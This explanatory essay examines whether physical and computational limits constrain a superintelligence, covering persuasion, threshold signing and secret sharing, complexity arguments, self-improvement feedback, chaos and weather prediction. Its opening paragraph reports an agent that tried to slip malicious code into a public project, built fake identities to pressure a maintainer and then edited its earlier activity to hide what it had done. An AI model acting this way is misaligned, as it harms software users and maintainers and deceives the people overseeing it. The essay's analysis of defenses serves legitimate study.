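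In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

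Some runs had faulty instructions that made the exercise look impossible by permitted means. AISI also can't be certain that the agent knew it was dealing with real people. The case shows that an agent can turn to social engineering to complete a task, but one refusal isn't enough to estimate how often maintainers would refuse. AISI wrote that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on alert people, with no technical barrier to stop a more capable agent.

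### Does persuasion have a ceiling?

The experiments on political opinion suggest that adding factual claims has diminishing returns. Persuasion rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each tripling had a similar effect. Going from 12 claims to 37 added about four points. If that pattern continued, another four points would take about 114 claims in a 14-minute conversation, or one every seven seconds, and few people would read that much.

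Making models larger may also bring diminishing returns. In 2025, Hackenburg and other colleagues compared single political messages from 24 models and found that the largest models were barely more persuasive than ones a tenth their size. Both results concern ordinary argument with strangers, so they don't establish a limit for a much more intelligent persuader, who might find untested approaches.

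People can limit what attackers achieve by deciding in advance what to refuse. A bank clerk might never change a supplier's account details without first ringing a number already on file. If she always follows that rule, no sender, however intelligent, can talk her out of making the call. But she has to keep to the rule under pressure and recognise when it applies. Bybit's signers thought they were approving a routine transfer, so a rule against unusual requests would not have helped them. Refusal can also shut out legitimate help. A maintainer who rejected all code from strangers would avoid attacks like the one AISI described, but would lose the work of honest volunteers.

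An average is also weak evidence of whether an attacker could persuade one chosen person. An average shift of 13 points could mean that everyone moved by 13 points, or that 13 people in 100 went from complete disagreement to complete agreement while the others didn't move. Among participants who had opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the different groups of people. Just over half of those who talked to the AI therefore still didn't support the policy, even though they had nothing to lose by changing their minds.

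Someone guarding a valuable key has much stronger reasons to refuse than the participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, who had at most £1 at stake. But an attacker can also study one person for months, come back with a new story after each refusal or pretend to be a friend, and the study did not test any of this.

### Requiring several people to agree

Defenders can design a system so that deceiving one person isn't enough to breach it, even though they can't guarantee that deceiving someone takes any minimum effort. In 1979, Adi Shamir published a way to split a secret into shares. With five shares and a threshold of three, any three holders can recover the secret, while any two learn nothing about it.

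Suppose the secret is 7. We choose a random curve that starts at 7, say 7 + 2x + 5x², and keep only the remainder after dividing each value by 11. The five holders receive the values at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 3, 9, 3, 7 and 10. The first three holders can recover the secret by taking three times the first share, subtracting three times the second and adding the third. This gives 9 − 27 + 3 = −15, and adding 22, a multiple of 11, gives 7.

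With only the first two shares, they get −18 plus an unknown third share. That share is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 10, and so is the secret. As with the one-time pad, even unlimited computing power wouldn't help them. Real schemes replace 11 with a much larger prime.

When three holders combine their shares, the whole secret briefly exists in one place, where a spy could copy it. Threshold approval avoids this by giving each holder a separate key and requiring three signatures, as Bybit's wallet did.

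Now suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of deceiving, bribing or coercing each of five holders, and that the outcomes are independent. There are ways to get exactly three, exactly four or all five:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086.

The attacker succeeds about 0.9% of the time, compared with 10% against a single holder.

| Chance of success with each holder | Chance of getting at least 3 of 5 |
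|---|---|
| 1% | 0.001% |
| 10% | 0.9% |
| 30% | 16% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 94% |

The rule helps a great deal against an attacker who usually fails with each person, but it is worse than having a single holder if the attacker usually succeeds. Two shares are provably useless, but no theorem guarantees that a superintelligence's success rate with each person will be low.

The holders may also fail together. If there is a 2% chance that the attacker takes over something all five rely on and so deceives them all at once, the attacker's total chance of success rises from 0.9% to about 2.8%. Requiring 6 of 10 holders instead would cut the chance of deceiving enough of them separately to about 0.015%, but the total would still be just over 2%.

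This happened at Bybit, where one altered web page misled all the signers. CertiK describes a similar attack on Radiant Capital, a cryptocurrency lending service. The attackers first got in by posing as a trusted former contractor, and they compromised several developers' devices.

### Separate screens, delays and hardware keys

To make failures more independent, each signer needs to read the instruction on a device that doesn't depend on the shared web page. Rivas and colleagues recommend devices that display instructions in readable form. They also suggest a simpler wallet program, built for Bybit, that could only transfer money. Its instructions would be short enough for a person to understand, and none could replace the program.

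Rivas and colleagues also propose a service that checks each instruction against fixed rules. At Bybit, anyone could submit an instruction that had enough signatures, and the thieves did so themselves. The service would therefore guarantee protection only if the wallet's program could not act without the service's approval.

Zealynx, a security company, recommends time delays and lists of approved destinations. A delay lets people cancel a bad instruction, but only if someone notices it. Bybit's staff realised something was wrong only after the money had moved, according to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*. During a delay no money would have been missing, so to notice the problem someone would have had to inspect the waiting instruction on a separate screen. Delays also make coercion harder, because a kidnapper has to hold the victim until the money moves.

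A cap on withdrawals can limit the damage when every other defense fails. If the wallet's program releases at most $10 million a day, thieves who deceive every signer can take only that much each day. Changes to the program need protection that also works when every signer is deceived, or the thieves will remove the cap first.

A hardware security key can protect a login even when a phishing email completely fools the user. The key signs a response that includes the website's address, so a response given to a fake site doesn't work on the real one. Google said in 2018 that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since it began requiring such keys in early 2017.

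Hardware keys would not have stopped Coinbase's bribed agents, who already had legitimate access. A company can still limit what a bribed agent can access, for example by letting agents open a customer's record only after that customer has asked for help.

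## Does computational complexity keep machines from far exceeding human ability?

Cryptographers make their problems hard on purpose. Some writers argue that most other valuable problems are hard too, so a machine much more intelligent than any human would achieve only a little more than humans do.

The science-fiction writer Ramez Naam made this argument in two blog posts in early 2014. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, he considers the idea that the first AI to surpass its makers would quickly design a better one, and so on until the machines were incomprehensibly intelligent. He calls this "almost certainly wrong" because the difficulty of most real problems grows much faster than their size. For example, chemists can buy trillions of times more computing per dollar than in the 1950s, but they still can't solve the exact equations for more than a few electrons, and designing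 minds may be a similar problem.

### Naam's arithmetic

Suppose that designing a mind of level n takes n² units of work, and that a mind of level n does n units of work in the time available. Naam originally imagined an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it. If the team is at level 1, the AI is at level 2 and does 2 units of work. That is enough to design a mind of level √2 (about 1.41), which is only about 70% as intelligent as the AI.

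This version is mistaken because the same rule would have limited a team at level 1 to designing a mind of level 1, but the team had just built one of level 2. Gwern also points out that the AI could easily match its own level by copying itself.

In Naam's updated post, the AI's intelligence rises by 40%, then 19%, then less each time, until it has doubled overall. We can reproduce these figures by giving every generation four times as long, so that the team does 4 units of work and builds an AI at level 2. That AI then does 8 units and builds a successor at level 2.83. The next generation reaches 3.36, and the levels approach 4 without passing it.

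The ceiling depends on how much time and hardware each generation has, as well as on the difficulty of the work. A thousand times as much of either would raise the ceiling from 4 to 4,000. If the work grew as 2ⁿ, doubling with each level, the same increase would raise it only from 4 to about 16. Naam thought exponential difficulty was quite possible, but nobody has measured how the difficulty of designing minds grows.

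Naam also describes companies as superhuman intelligences that already work on improving themselves. Intel uses tens of thousands of people and a vast number of processors to design better processors, which then help design the next ones. Yet the time chips took to double in power stayed roughly constant. In 2020, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that each doubling needed 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

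Hertling (2014), in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, admired both posts but was less sure of the conclusion. He compared the question to estimating the number of alien civilisations, which depends on several probabilities that nobody knows well.

Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, made a related argument about jobs. In a passage Gwern quotes, he says theorists have proved that some mathematical problems will always be difficult or impossible for computers, so people who can push back that boundary need never fear running out of work. Gwern replies that chess and Go, Myhrvold's own examples of superhuman AI, are computationally hard in the same way. Go on a large enough board is at least as hard as any problem in NP, yet machines still beat every human at the game.

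Myhrvold's prediction looks less plausible after 2026, when AI systems produced hundreds of new mathematical results without overcoming any proved limit. A problem that is hard for every computer is also hard for mathematicians, so these limits give people no advantage over machines.

### Gwern's reply to each premise

Naam and Myhrvold left several steps unstated. Gwern fills them in:

1. Most tasks that matter to an intelligent agent are computationally hard, like 3-SAT or the travelling salesman problem.
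2. Anyone can solve such tasks only when they are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals.
4. Solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.

If all of this is true of each AI, and the combined effect of many AIs is also small, then AI will change little. Gwern accepts that this conclusion follows from the five premises but thinks each of them is doubtful or false.

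Hardness theorems usually concern methods that always find the exact best answer, even in the worst case, which people rarely need. Gwern cites an exact solution to the travelling salesman problem for 85,900 cities, as well as a world tour of 1,904,711 cities. The number of possible world tours has more than 11 million digits, but by 2007 people had found one within 0.0474% of the shortest.

A planner can prove that a route through a set of cities is close to the shortest possible tour without knowing that tour. Consider the shortest network of roads that joins all the cities. Removing one leg from the shortest tour leaves a network that still joins them all, so the shortest network is no longer than the shortest tour. Walking along every road of the shortest network twice visits each city and returns to the start, so this walk is at most twice as long as the shortest tour. Better methods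 give a tighter guarantee, and calculations for a particular map can tighten it much further.

Gwern lists other ways to avoid the worst case:

- **Typical inputs.** Software for planning has solved logic problems with 1.46 million variables and 141 million conditions. These problems came from practical tasks, whose structure the software could exploit.
- **Randomness.** A fast test for prime numbers uses random choices and wrongly accepts a non-prime at most a quarter of the time. After 50 independent runs, the chance of a mistake is below one in 10³⁰, far less than the chance of a hardware fault.
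- **Specialised methods.** Sorting a million items by comparing pairs takes about 20 million comparisons. If the items are exam marks from 0 to 100, a program can simply count how many times each mark occurs, in one pass.
- **An easier environment.** A warehouse robot that sees poorly can follow barcodes on the floor.

These methods don't always work. In 3-SAT, tossing a coin for each variable meets seven-eighths of the conditions on average, because each condition involves three variables and only one of their eight settings breaks it. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can guarantee noticeably more, even when it is possible to meet them all. Few theorists expect randomness to make NP-complete problems easy. Gwern's examples refute the claim that hard problems always stop a clever agent, but because each shortcut depends on the task, they don't establish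 that every useful problem has one.

Complexity limits don't rule out a large lead for the best agent, because complexity theory deliberately ignores constant factors, such as whether each step takes a second or a nanosecond. Better code and specialised chips can make a program thousands of times faster without changing how its running time grows. An AI could also acquire more computers, and Gwern says we are nowhere near the limit of what people could build on Earth.

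Faster machines barely help when the work grows exponentially with the size of the problem, so pointing to better hardware is a strong reply to the argument from complexity only where someone has already found a method that avoids such growth.

Aaronson argues, in a passage Gwern quotes, that if P ≠ NP, the limit applies to human brains as well as to digital computers, so it can't determine how far apart they are. He adds that to defeat humanity, robots would only need better rules of thumb than the ones people inherited from evolution, not an efficient way to solve every NP problem. Nor, he says, would a proof of P = NP guarantee their victory.

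A small advantage can bring a large reward, as when the winner of a contest takes everything by a narrow margin. A shipping company earns a profit of only a few percent, so cutting the last 1–2% of waste from its routes could put it well ahead of its rivals. Gwern also compares humans with cats. Humans have about 113 times as many neurons, and although each additional neuron probably brought less benefit than the one before, humans reached the Moon.

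Small advantages can accumulate, because the more decisions a contest involves, the less often the weaker side wins by luck. Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating was about 2882, and a leading program in 2016 was rated 3358, which gives the program an expected score of 94% per game. If we treat that as its chance of winning each game, it would win 99.8% of five-game matches.

An AI no better than a person at any single task could still matter because companies could run many copies of it. Training a world-class human Go player takes more than 15 years, while a company can copy a program onto another machine in minutes. Gwern argues that millions of human-level minds running on cheap hardware would transform society even if they solved no larger problems than people do.

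Gwern's case against the general argument is convincing, but he doesn't estimate how capable machines could become. He says doing so would require a detailed analysis linking computing power to performance on particular tasks, and then to economic or military results.

### Chemistry as a test

Chemistry is a good test of Naam's argument because physicists already know the exact equation that governs it, the Schrödinger equation of quantum mechanics. In principle, anyone can solve this equation to calculate a material's band gap, a range of energies that its electrons can't have. The band gap determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell can absorb.

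The electrons all repel each other, so the solver can't deal with them one at a time. The repeating unit of a salt crystal can be as small as one sodium atom and one chlorine atom, with 28 electrons between them. On a grid with 10 points in each direction, each electron has 1,000 possible positions, so describing every combination takes 1,000²⁸, or 10⁸⁴, numbers. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so no ordinary computer could store the solution in this form.

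Physicists use approximations instead. The fastest common one, called LDA, replaces the full description with the density of electrons at each point, and it often gets band gaps wrong by a factor of two or more. A method called GW is much more accurate, but its running time grows faster with the number of electrons. The table assumes that LDA takes one minute for 100 electrons on a supercomputer, and that the two methods differ only in how their running time grows.

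| Electrons | LDA, growing as n³ | GW, growing as n⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

In a comparison published in 2006, even the best version of GW was wrong by 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide. A physicist who works on such calculations argues that no current method can guarantee an error below 1% for an arbitrary new material, and that there is no good reason to assume a superintelligence would find one. On this view, an AI would often have to run experiments in cases where people imagine it calculating a perfect plan, and experiments take time, can go wrong and can attract attention.

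Critics replied that the same reasoning would have ruled out AlphaFold. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape. If each of 100 links could take three positions, there would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ shapes to try. Finding the best one is NP-hard in a simplified model of folding. But in 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many protein shapes about as accurately as experiments could measure them. It had learned from about 170,000 known structures and from comparing related proteins, without simulating the folding.

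AlphaFold's success is consistent with the NP-hardness result because natural proteins are not worst cases. Living things depend on proteins that fold reliably, often in less than a second, so evolved proteins are mostly tractable. AlphaFold may do less well on amino-acid chains that never evolved.

The physicist answered that two problems in different fields need not be equally hard. Researchers can often model a protein's atoms as balls joined by springs, but a band gap depends directly on the quantum behaviour of electrons. AlphaFold's accuracy was also closer to 90% than to 99.9%.

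Neural networks have since made progress on the quantum problem too. In 2020, another DeepMind team trained a network to approximate the complete quantum state of molecules with up to 30 electrons, without storing a separate number for every combination of electron positions. In 2025, Microsoft researchers published Skala, a learned correction for the family of methods that includes LDA. It predicts the energy needed to break small molecules into atoms about as accurately as chemists usually need, with much less computation than earlier methods of that accuracy.

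Skala was trained on computationally demanding calculations on molecules, so its success does not guarantee a correct band gap for an arbitrary crystal. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, can also predict how proteins bind to DNA and to drug-like molecules, but it mostly produces static structures and is unreliable for parts of proteins that have no fixed shape.

Norbert Schuch and Frank Verstraete showed in 2009 that an efficient way to calculate the exact correction for every system of electrons would also solve every problem in NP efficiently, so no such method exists if some NP problems can't be solved efficiently. But this is a worst-case result, and nobody has shown that diamond is a hard case. About 280 reliable qubits could hold a state as complex as the one in the salt example, though a quantum computer might still take a long time to find the right state.

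Physicists don't always need 1% accuracy. To find a new material, they can use a rough calculation to discard 90% of several thousand candidates, apply a more accurate one to the rest, and make the last few in a laboratory. A more capable AI could improve each stage without solving the exact equation.

### Why encryption is different

If one bit of a 128-bit AES key is wrong, the message decrypts to apparent nonsense, just as it would if half the bits were wrong. A codebreaker therefore can't start with a rough guess and improve it, as an attacker could with the device that checked its secret code one byte at a time.

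Cryptographers also choose problems that are hard on typical inputs and then pick the key at random. Few other tasks have both properties.

| Task | Who sets the problem | Value of a nearly correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Planning a delivery route | Customers, by where they live | Almost the full saving |
| Calculating a band gap | Nature | Enough to choose which materials to test |
| Winning at chess | An opponent, within the rules | A win, if the opponent's moves are worse |
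| Finding a cipher's key | The defender, at random | None |

Randomness and approximation give codebreakers little help, and a thousandfold increase in speed lets them search keys only ten bits longer in the same time. Of the methods on Gwern's list, changing the problem works best, and attackers do this when they steal the key or deceive its owner. Gwern concludes that the difficulty of factoring is often among the least important parts of a system's security.

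No machine can guess a good cipher key, but that is weak evidence about whether a machine could run a company or design a drug far better than people can.

### Does AI research sustain its own acceleration?

Naam's argument about machines designing better machines now depends on measuring an exponent. In his n² example, the exponent is 0.5, so doubling a mind's level multiplies its successor's level by only 2^0.5. Each gain leads to a smaller one and the process levels off if the exponent is below 1, while the gains grow if it is above 1. Economists call such an exponent an elasticity and can try to estimate it from data.

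In September 2026, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues published a tentative estimate for AI research in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They multiplied three effects: how much AI models speed up research, how much that research improves the efficiency of training methods, and how much those efficiency gains improve the next models. Their threshold is the point at which progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and computers did not grow.

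One estimate measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. It finds that AI progress would cross the threshold if each one-point rise in the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports from engineers suggest that the gain has been about 9% since coding agents appeared.

That puts the feedback at roughly 0.6 of the strength it needs to sustain acceleration on its own. In a simplified picture, one improvement leads to a second that is 0.6 times as large, a third that is 0.36 times as large, and so on, adding up to 2.5 times the original. At a strength of 0.9, the total would be ten times the original. Feedback below the required strength can therefore still speed up research a great deal. Cunningham and colleagues stress that their data are poor and that the 9% figure appears to be rising.

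The feedback could also weaken if AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose that training a model has two stages of equal cost, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper. The total cost falls by just under half, and further progress on that stage would save little more. Some parts also have a fixed limit. For example, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues expect that such bottlenecks could produce temporary spurts of growth.

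Naam is more sceptical in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, also from September 2026, estimating that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, it would need to be only about 1.7 times stronger. The gap between these estimates is a good reason not to rely heavily on either.

Part of Naam's evidence comes from OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, its models succeeded without help 86% of the time. Their success rate fell to 80% on tasks of about 15 minutes, whereas Naam's extrapolation from coding benchmarks suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol's would fall to 80% on tasks of about four hours. He acknowledges that the two sets of tasks differ and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

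These records are strong evidence that the models could not yet do research alone. They are weaker evidence about the strength of the feedback, because a model that needs frequent help can still make a researcher much faster.

Later evidence is mixed. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes a report on Anthropic by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check this because it relies on private data and Anthropic's own capability index. Noahpinion also describes work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last.

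Several forecasters expected faster progress after reading METR's report. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Zvi gives a somewhat under 50% chance that an AI able to fully automate AI research will arrive in 2027, and thinks people should have changed their forecasts months earlier.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that research can speed up without becoming self-amplifying, and that self-amplification can begin before any speedup is visible. It also finds that companies that learn from each other's improvements could cross the threshold for self-amplification together even if none could alone.

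Crossing it would not mean that intelligence becomes infinite on some date. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Forethought, 2026), Toby Ord finds that such growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. He notes that growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite in a finite time, and that the time each generation takes limits how many there can be. If training a new model always takes at least a month, for example, there can be at most twelve generations a year.

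Gwern thinks the right test is whether growth in intelligence stops far above human ability, not whether it runs away, since physics would eventually stop it. In Naam's corrected example, each gain is smaller than the last, but the final AI is still four times as intelligent as the entire team that built the first one.

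## Do chaos and irreducible computation limit prediction and planning?

Complexity theory doesn't rule out machines that plan far better than people do. But most plans depend on predictions, and thinking harder doesn't always improve a prediction. In a chaotic system, small errors in a forecaster's knowledge of the present grow until they make the forecast useless. In other systems, even a forecaster who knows the present exactly may have no quicker way to find the outcome than to work through every step.

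### How quickly errors grow

Suppose a forecaster measures the starting state of a system with an error δ, and errors grow exponentially at a rate λ. After a time t, the error is δe^(λt). The forecast becomes useless when this reaches Δ, the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. Setting δe^(λt) equal to Δ and solving for t gives

t ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

Better instruments help only a little, because the length of the forecast grows with the logarithm of the measurement's precision. Measuring the starting state ten times more precisely adds (ln 10)/λ, or about 2.3/λ, to that length, however precise the measurement already was.

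The pinball example from the start of the report shows where λ comes from. Heninger (2023) considers a ball bouncing between disks with a radius of 2 centimetres and gaps of 5 centimetres. Two balls approach a disk on parallel paths a small distance d apart. They hit the curved surface at slightly different angles and leave in directions that differ by at least 2d/2 = d radians, with d in centimetres. After crossing the 5-centimetre gap, they are at least 5d apart. If we count time in bounces, λ is therefore at least ln 5, and each extra digit of precision adds at most 1.4 bounces.

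| Error in the ball's starting position | Bounces before the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 1.9 |
| 1 thousandth of a millimetre | 6.2 |
| Width of an atom (10⁻¹⁰ metres) | 11.9 |
| 10⁻¹⁷ metres | 21.9 |

Heninger argues that nobody could predict more than 12 bounces of a pinball, because the uncertainty principle of quantum mechanics rules out placing the ball with better than atomic precision. This limit seems too strict for something so heavy. For an 80-gram ball, the principle alone would allow an error of roughly 10⁻¹⁷ metres, but that adds only ten bounces, and vibrating atoms in the disks would probably ruin the prediction much sooner. Predicting 100 bounces would require an error below about 10⁻⁷¹ metres, and physicists doubt that distances below 10⁻³⁵ metres have any meaning.

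In 1814, Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew the position of everything and could calculate the whole future. Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson of AI Impacts reply that even if exact knowledge of the present would be enough to do this, approximate knowledge of a chaotic system isn't enough to predict its distant future even approximately. They add that the system's statistics are often still predictable, such as how often a ball bouncing among several disks hits each one, but in some systems the statistics also change unpredictably.

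### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Weather is the best-tested case, because forecasters find out every day how well they did. Meteorologists have long believed that nobody can forecast day-to-day weather more than about two weeks ahead. The figure goes back to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days, which amounts to sevenfold growth in two weeks.

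In 1969, Edward Lorenz gave a reason why better measurements couldn't push this limit back indefinitely. In the atmosphere, small disturbances grow faster than large ones. Suppose that an error the size of a large storm takes a week to ruin the global forecast, that an error half as wide takes half a week to grow to the size of the storm, and that each further halving adds half as much time as the one before. The total is 7 + 3.5 + 1.75 + …, which never exceeds 14 days, however small the first error was. Each extra digit of precision therefore extends the forecast by less than the previous digit did. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect, although many people use the name for any sensitivity to small changes.

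Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, describe how tiny errors grow in the atmosphere. They grow fastest in thunderstorms and rain, where they scramble the pattern of clouds within 6 to 12 hours. Waves in the air then spread the errors, and after about two weeks they affect even the largest weather patterns.

Selz and Craig ran a physics-based weather model with starting errors ranging from today's size down to a thousandth of it. Until the errors were about a tenth of today's size, each reduction lengthened the forecast as the formula predicts. Below that, the gains shrank, and the forecasts levelled off at 12 to 13 days. The exact limit depends on how much error a user will accept. An earlier estimate was that a tenfold cut in measurement errors would extend useful forecasts from about 10 days to about 15.

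The two-week limit on weather forecasts rests on simplified theory and simulations rather than a mathematical proof. Nobody can test it directly by rerunning the real atmosphere with one thunderstorm slightly altered.

### An AI result beyond 30 days

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged the limit using GraphCast, an AI forecasting model trained on decades of past weather. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they ran a forecast, compared it with the actual weather, calculated how to change the starting conditions to reduce the error, and repeated the process many times.

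Adjusting the forecasts' starting conditions cut the average squared error at ten days by 86%, and by at least 77% in every case. In a smaller set of 61 longer runs, the adjusted forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days and remained detectably better than the unadjusted ones for 33 days.

Vonich and Hakim used the later weather to choose the starting conditions, so these were not forecasts in the ordinary sense. They say they have no way to find such conditions in real time. Chaos also makes this kind of fitting easier, because tiny changes at the start have large effects later, and someone who already knows the outcome can choose changes that steer the simulation towards it.

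The changes to the starting conditions looked realistic because they were no larger than ordinary measurement errors and, on average, formed a physically sensible pattern, a stronger circulation of air in the tropics. Vonich and Hakim suggested that small-scale errors may affect large-scale weather only weakly. But much of the adjustment apparently compensated for GraphCast's own faults. When they gave the adjusted starting conditions to Pangu-Weather, a different AI model, the improvement peaked at 21% on day four, compared with 62% for GraphCast on the same day.

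A year and a half later, Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, left the starting conditions unchanged and instead adjusted GraphCast itself, separately for each date. This reduced the error over ten days by 76%, almost as much as the 79% they got by adjusting the starting conditions. Even a correction with only 1,536 parameters, in a model with 36.7 million, cut the error on day ten by 71%.

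If either adjustment works about equally well, success doesn't show that the original starting conditions caused the error. Vonich and Hakim then allowed a change to the starting conditions only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. Under this rule, changing the starting conditions alone reduced GraphCast's error by 31% instead of 79%. They now say they are less sure that their 30-day result reveals a longer natural limit, because they can't separate real improvement from overfitting.

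Another objection is that AI weather models don't reproduce the butterfly effect. Selz and Craig tested six of them with tiny starting errors. Some behaved as if better measurements could extend forecasts indefinitely. Others appeared to reach a limit, but only because of numerical noise, and some of that noise disappeared when the same model ran on a different kind of processor. A model that lacks the mechanism behind the two-week limit is poor evidence that the mechanism doesn't matter, and Selz and Craig trust physics-based models more on this question. Vonich and Hakim reply that they compared GraphCast with real weather, not with another run of the same model. Their own follow-up weakened this reply by raising the possibility of overfitting.

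*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of why these models forecast so well anyway. The training data leave out small, fast motions of the air. The models learn the average effect of those motions on large weather patterns without simulating them, and so avoid the fast-growing errors that the small motions would introduce. In a simplified version of the atmosphere, an AI trained without the small motions had a λ for the large ones about one-eighth of the true value.

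Hassanzadeh and colleagues also cite an old estimate that forecasting from past weather alone would require about 10³⁰ years of records. AI models can forecast with about 40 years of records. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would search the records for a day almost identical to today, so it applied only to that method. The two-week limit is harder to overcome because it comes from limits on what anyone can know about the current state of the atmosphere.

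People can still predict slow or averaged features of the weather further ahead, such as whether a month will be unusually wet. Dong and Mengaldo (*S2S-JEPA*, 2026) trained a model to predict only the slowly changing parts of the atmosphere. It performed about as well overall as the leading physics-based system, and better on several measures for forecasts five to six weeks ahead. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025) describes a model that learned from more than 10,000 years of simulated weather, because real records are too short to show slow climate processes well.

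Running a daily forecast model for longer isn't enough to achieve this. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine AI models for a simulated year each. Some became unstable, some drifted away from realistic conditions and some stopped reproducing the seasons.

### Processes with no shortcut

In the 1980s, the physicist Stephen Wolfram described a different obstacle, computational irreducibility. A process is irreducible if no method can find its outcome much faster than running it step by step.

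His favourite examples are cellular automata. In these, each cell in a row contains 0 or 1, and a rule produces the next row from the current one. Under rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours was 1. Under rule 30, a cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value if the cell itself or its right neighbour was 1, and otherwise copies its left neighbour. Both patterns below start from a single 1.

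| Step | Rule 90 | Rule 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000010000 | 000010000 |
| 1 | 000101000 | 000111000 |
| 2 | 001000100 | 001100100 |
| 3 | 010101010 | 011011110 |
| 4 | 100000001 | 110010001 |

Rule 90 has a shortcut. Whenever the number of steps is a power of two, the row contains exactly two 1s, one that many cells to the left of the centre and the other that many cells to the right. We therefore know what row 1,048,576 (2^20) looks like without calculating the rows before it.

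Rule 30 is just as simple, but its middle column (1, 1, 0, 1, 1, …) looks random. In 2019, Wolfram offered $10,000 to anyone who could settle whether finding the nth digit of that column always takes at least about n steps. He suspected that it does but had no proof.

Mathematicians have proved that some processes have no large shortcut. In a proof published in 2004, Matthew Cook showed that rule 110, a close relative of rule 30, is universal, meaning that it can carry out any computation given the right starting row. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns had shown in 1965 that some long computations can't be made much shorter by any method. Since rule 110 can run those computations, no method that works for every starting row can predict it much faster than running it. Some questions about its eventual behaviour are even undecidable.

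Wolfram goes much further, conjecturing that almost every process that isn't obviously simple is as powerful as a universal computer, and hence that irreducibility is common in nature. Nobody has proved this, and it is hard to state precisely. A universal system can also be easy to predict in practice. For example, a laptop can run any program, but its owner knows that it will show a login screen when she turns it on.

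Coarse features may be predictable even when details are not. After a million steps, rule 30's pattern is 2,000,001 cells wide, because it grows by one cell on each side at every step. In 2004, Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld found that they could predict some seemingly irreducible automata by grouping cells into blocks and ignoring some of the detail.

Computational irreducibility restricts a powerful forecaster less than chaos does. Someone who knows the exact starting state and has a computer a thousand times faster than the process can simulate it in a thousandth of the time. Doubling the computer's speed doubles how far ahead she can predict in a given time, whereas doubling the precision of a measurement in a chaotic system extends the forecast by only a fixed amount of time.

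### What can a reasoner learn from very little data?

Some people think a superintelligence would need very few observations. In his 2008 story *That Alien Message*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would invent general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, "by the time it had seen the third frame of a falling apple". He adds that the theory might not be its leading hypothesis, but would be under direct consideration.

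The blogger titotal disputes this in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, arguing that a reasoner with so little data couldn't even establish Newton's theory of gravity. The frames might come from a simulation with different laws. Physicists accepted general relativity because of evidence that a falling apple doesn't provide, including a small shift in Mercury's orbit and the bending of starlight near the Sun.

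A rough calculation supports titotal. At 30 frames per second, an apple dropped at the first frame has fallen about 2.2 centimetres by the third. Near the Earth's surface, Einstein's corrections to Newton's theory are around one part in a billion. Over 2.2 centimetres, that is less than the width of an atom, while one webcam pixel covers perhaps a millimetre, so no one could use the frames to choose between the two theories.

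A weaker version of Yudkowsky's claim holds. A reasoner who works through every simple mathematical theory will eventually reach general relativity, even without a webcam. A better reasoner can also extract more from the same data than people do. But thinking of a theory isn't grounds for believing it, and someone who wants to act on it has to collect observations that distinguish it from its rivals.

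In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, listed five things that can limit what extra intelligence achieves: the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, the intrinsic complexity of chaotic systems, constraints from humans such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics. Collecting data can be slow because cells divide and animals age at their own pace, and experiments often have to wait for the results of earlier ones.

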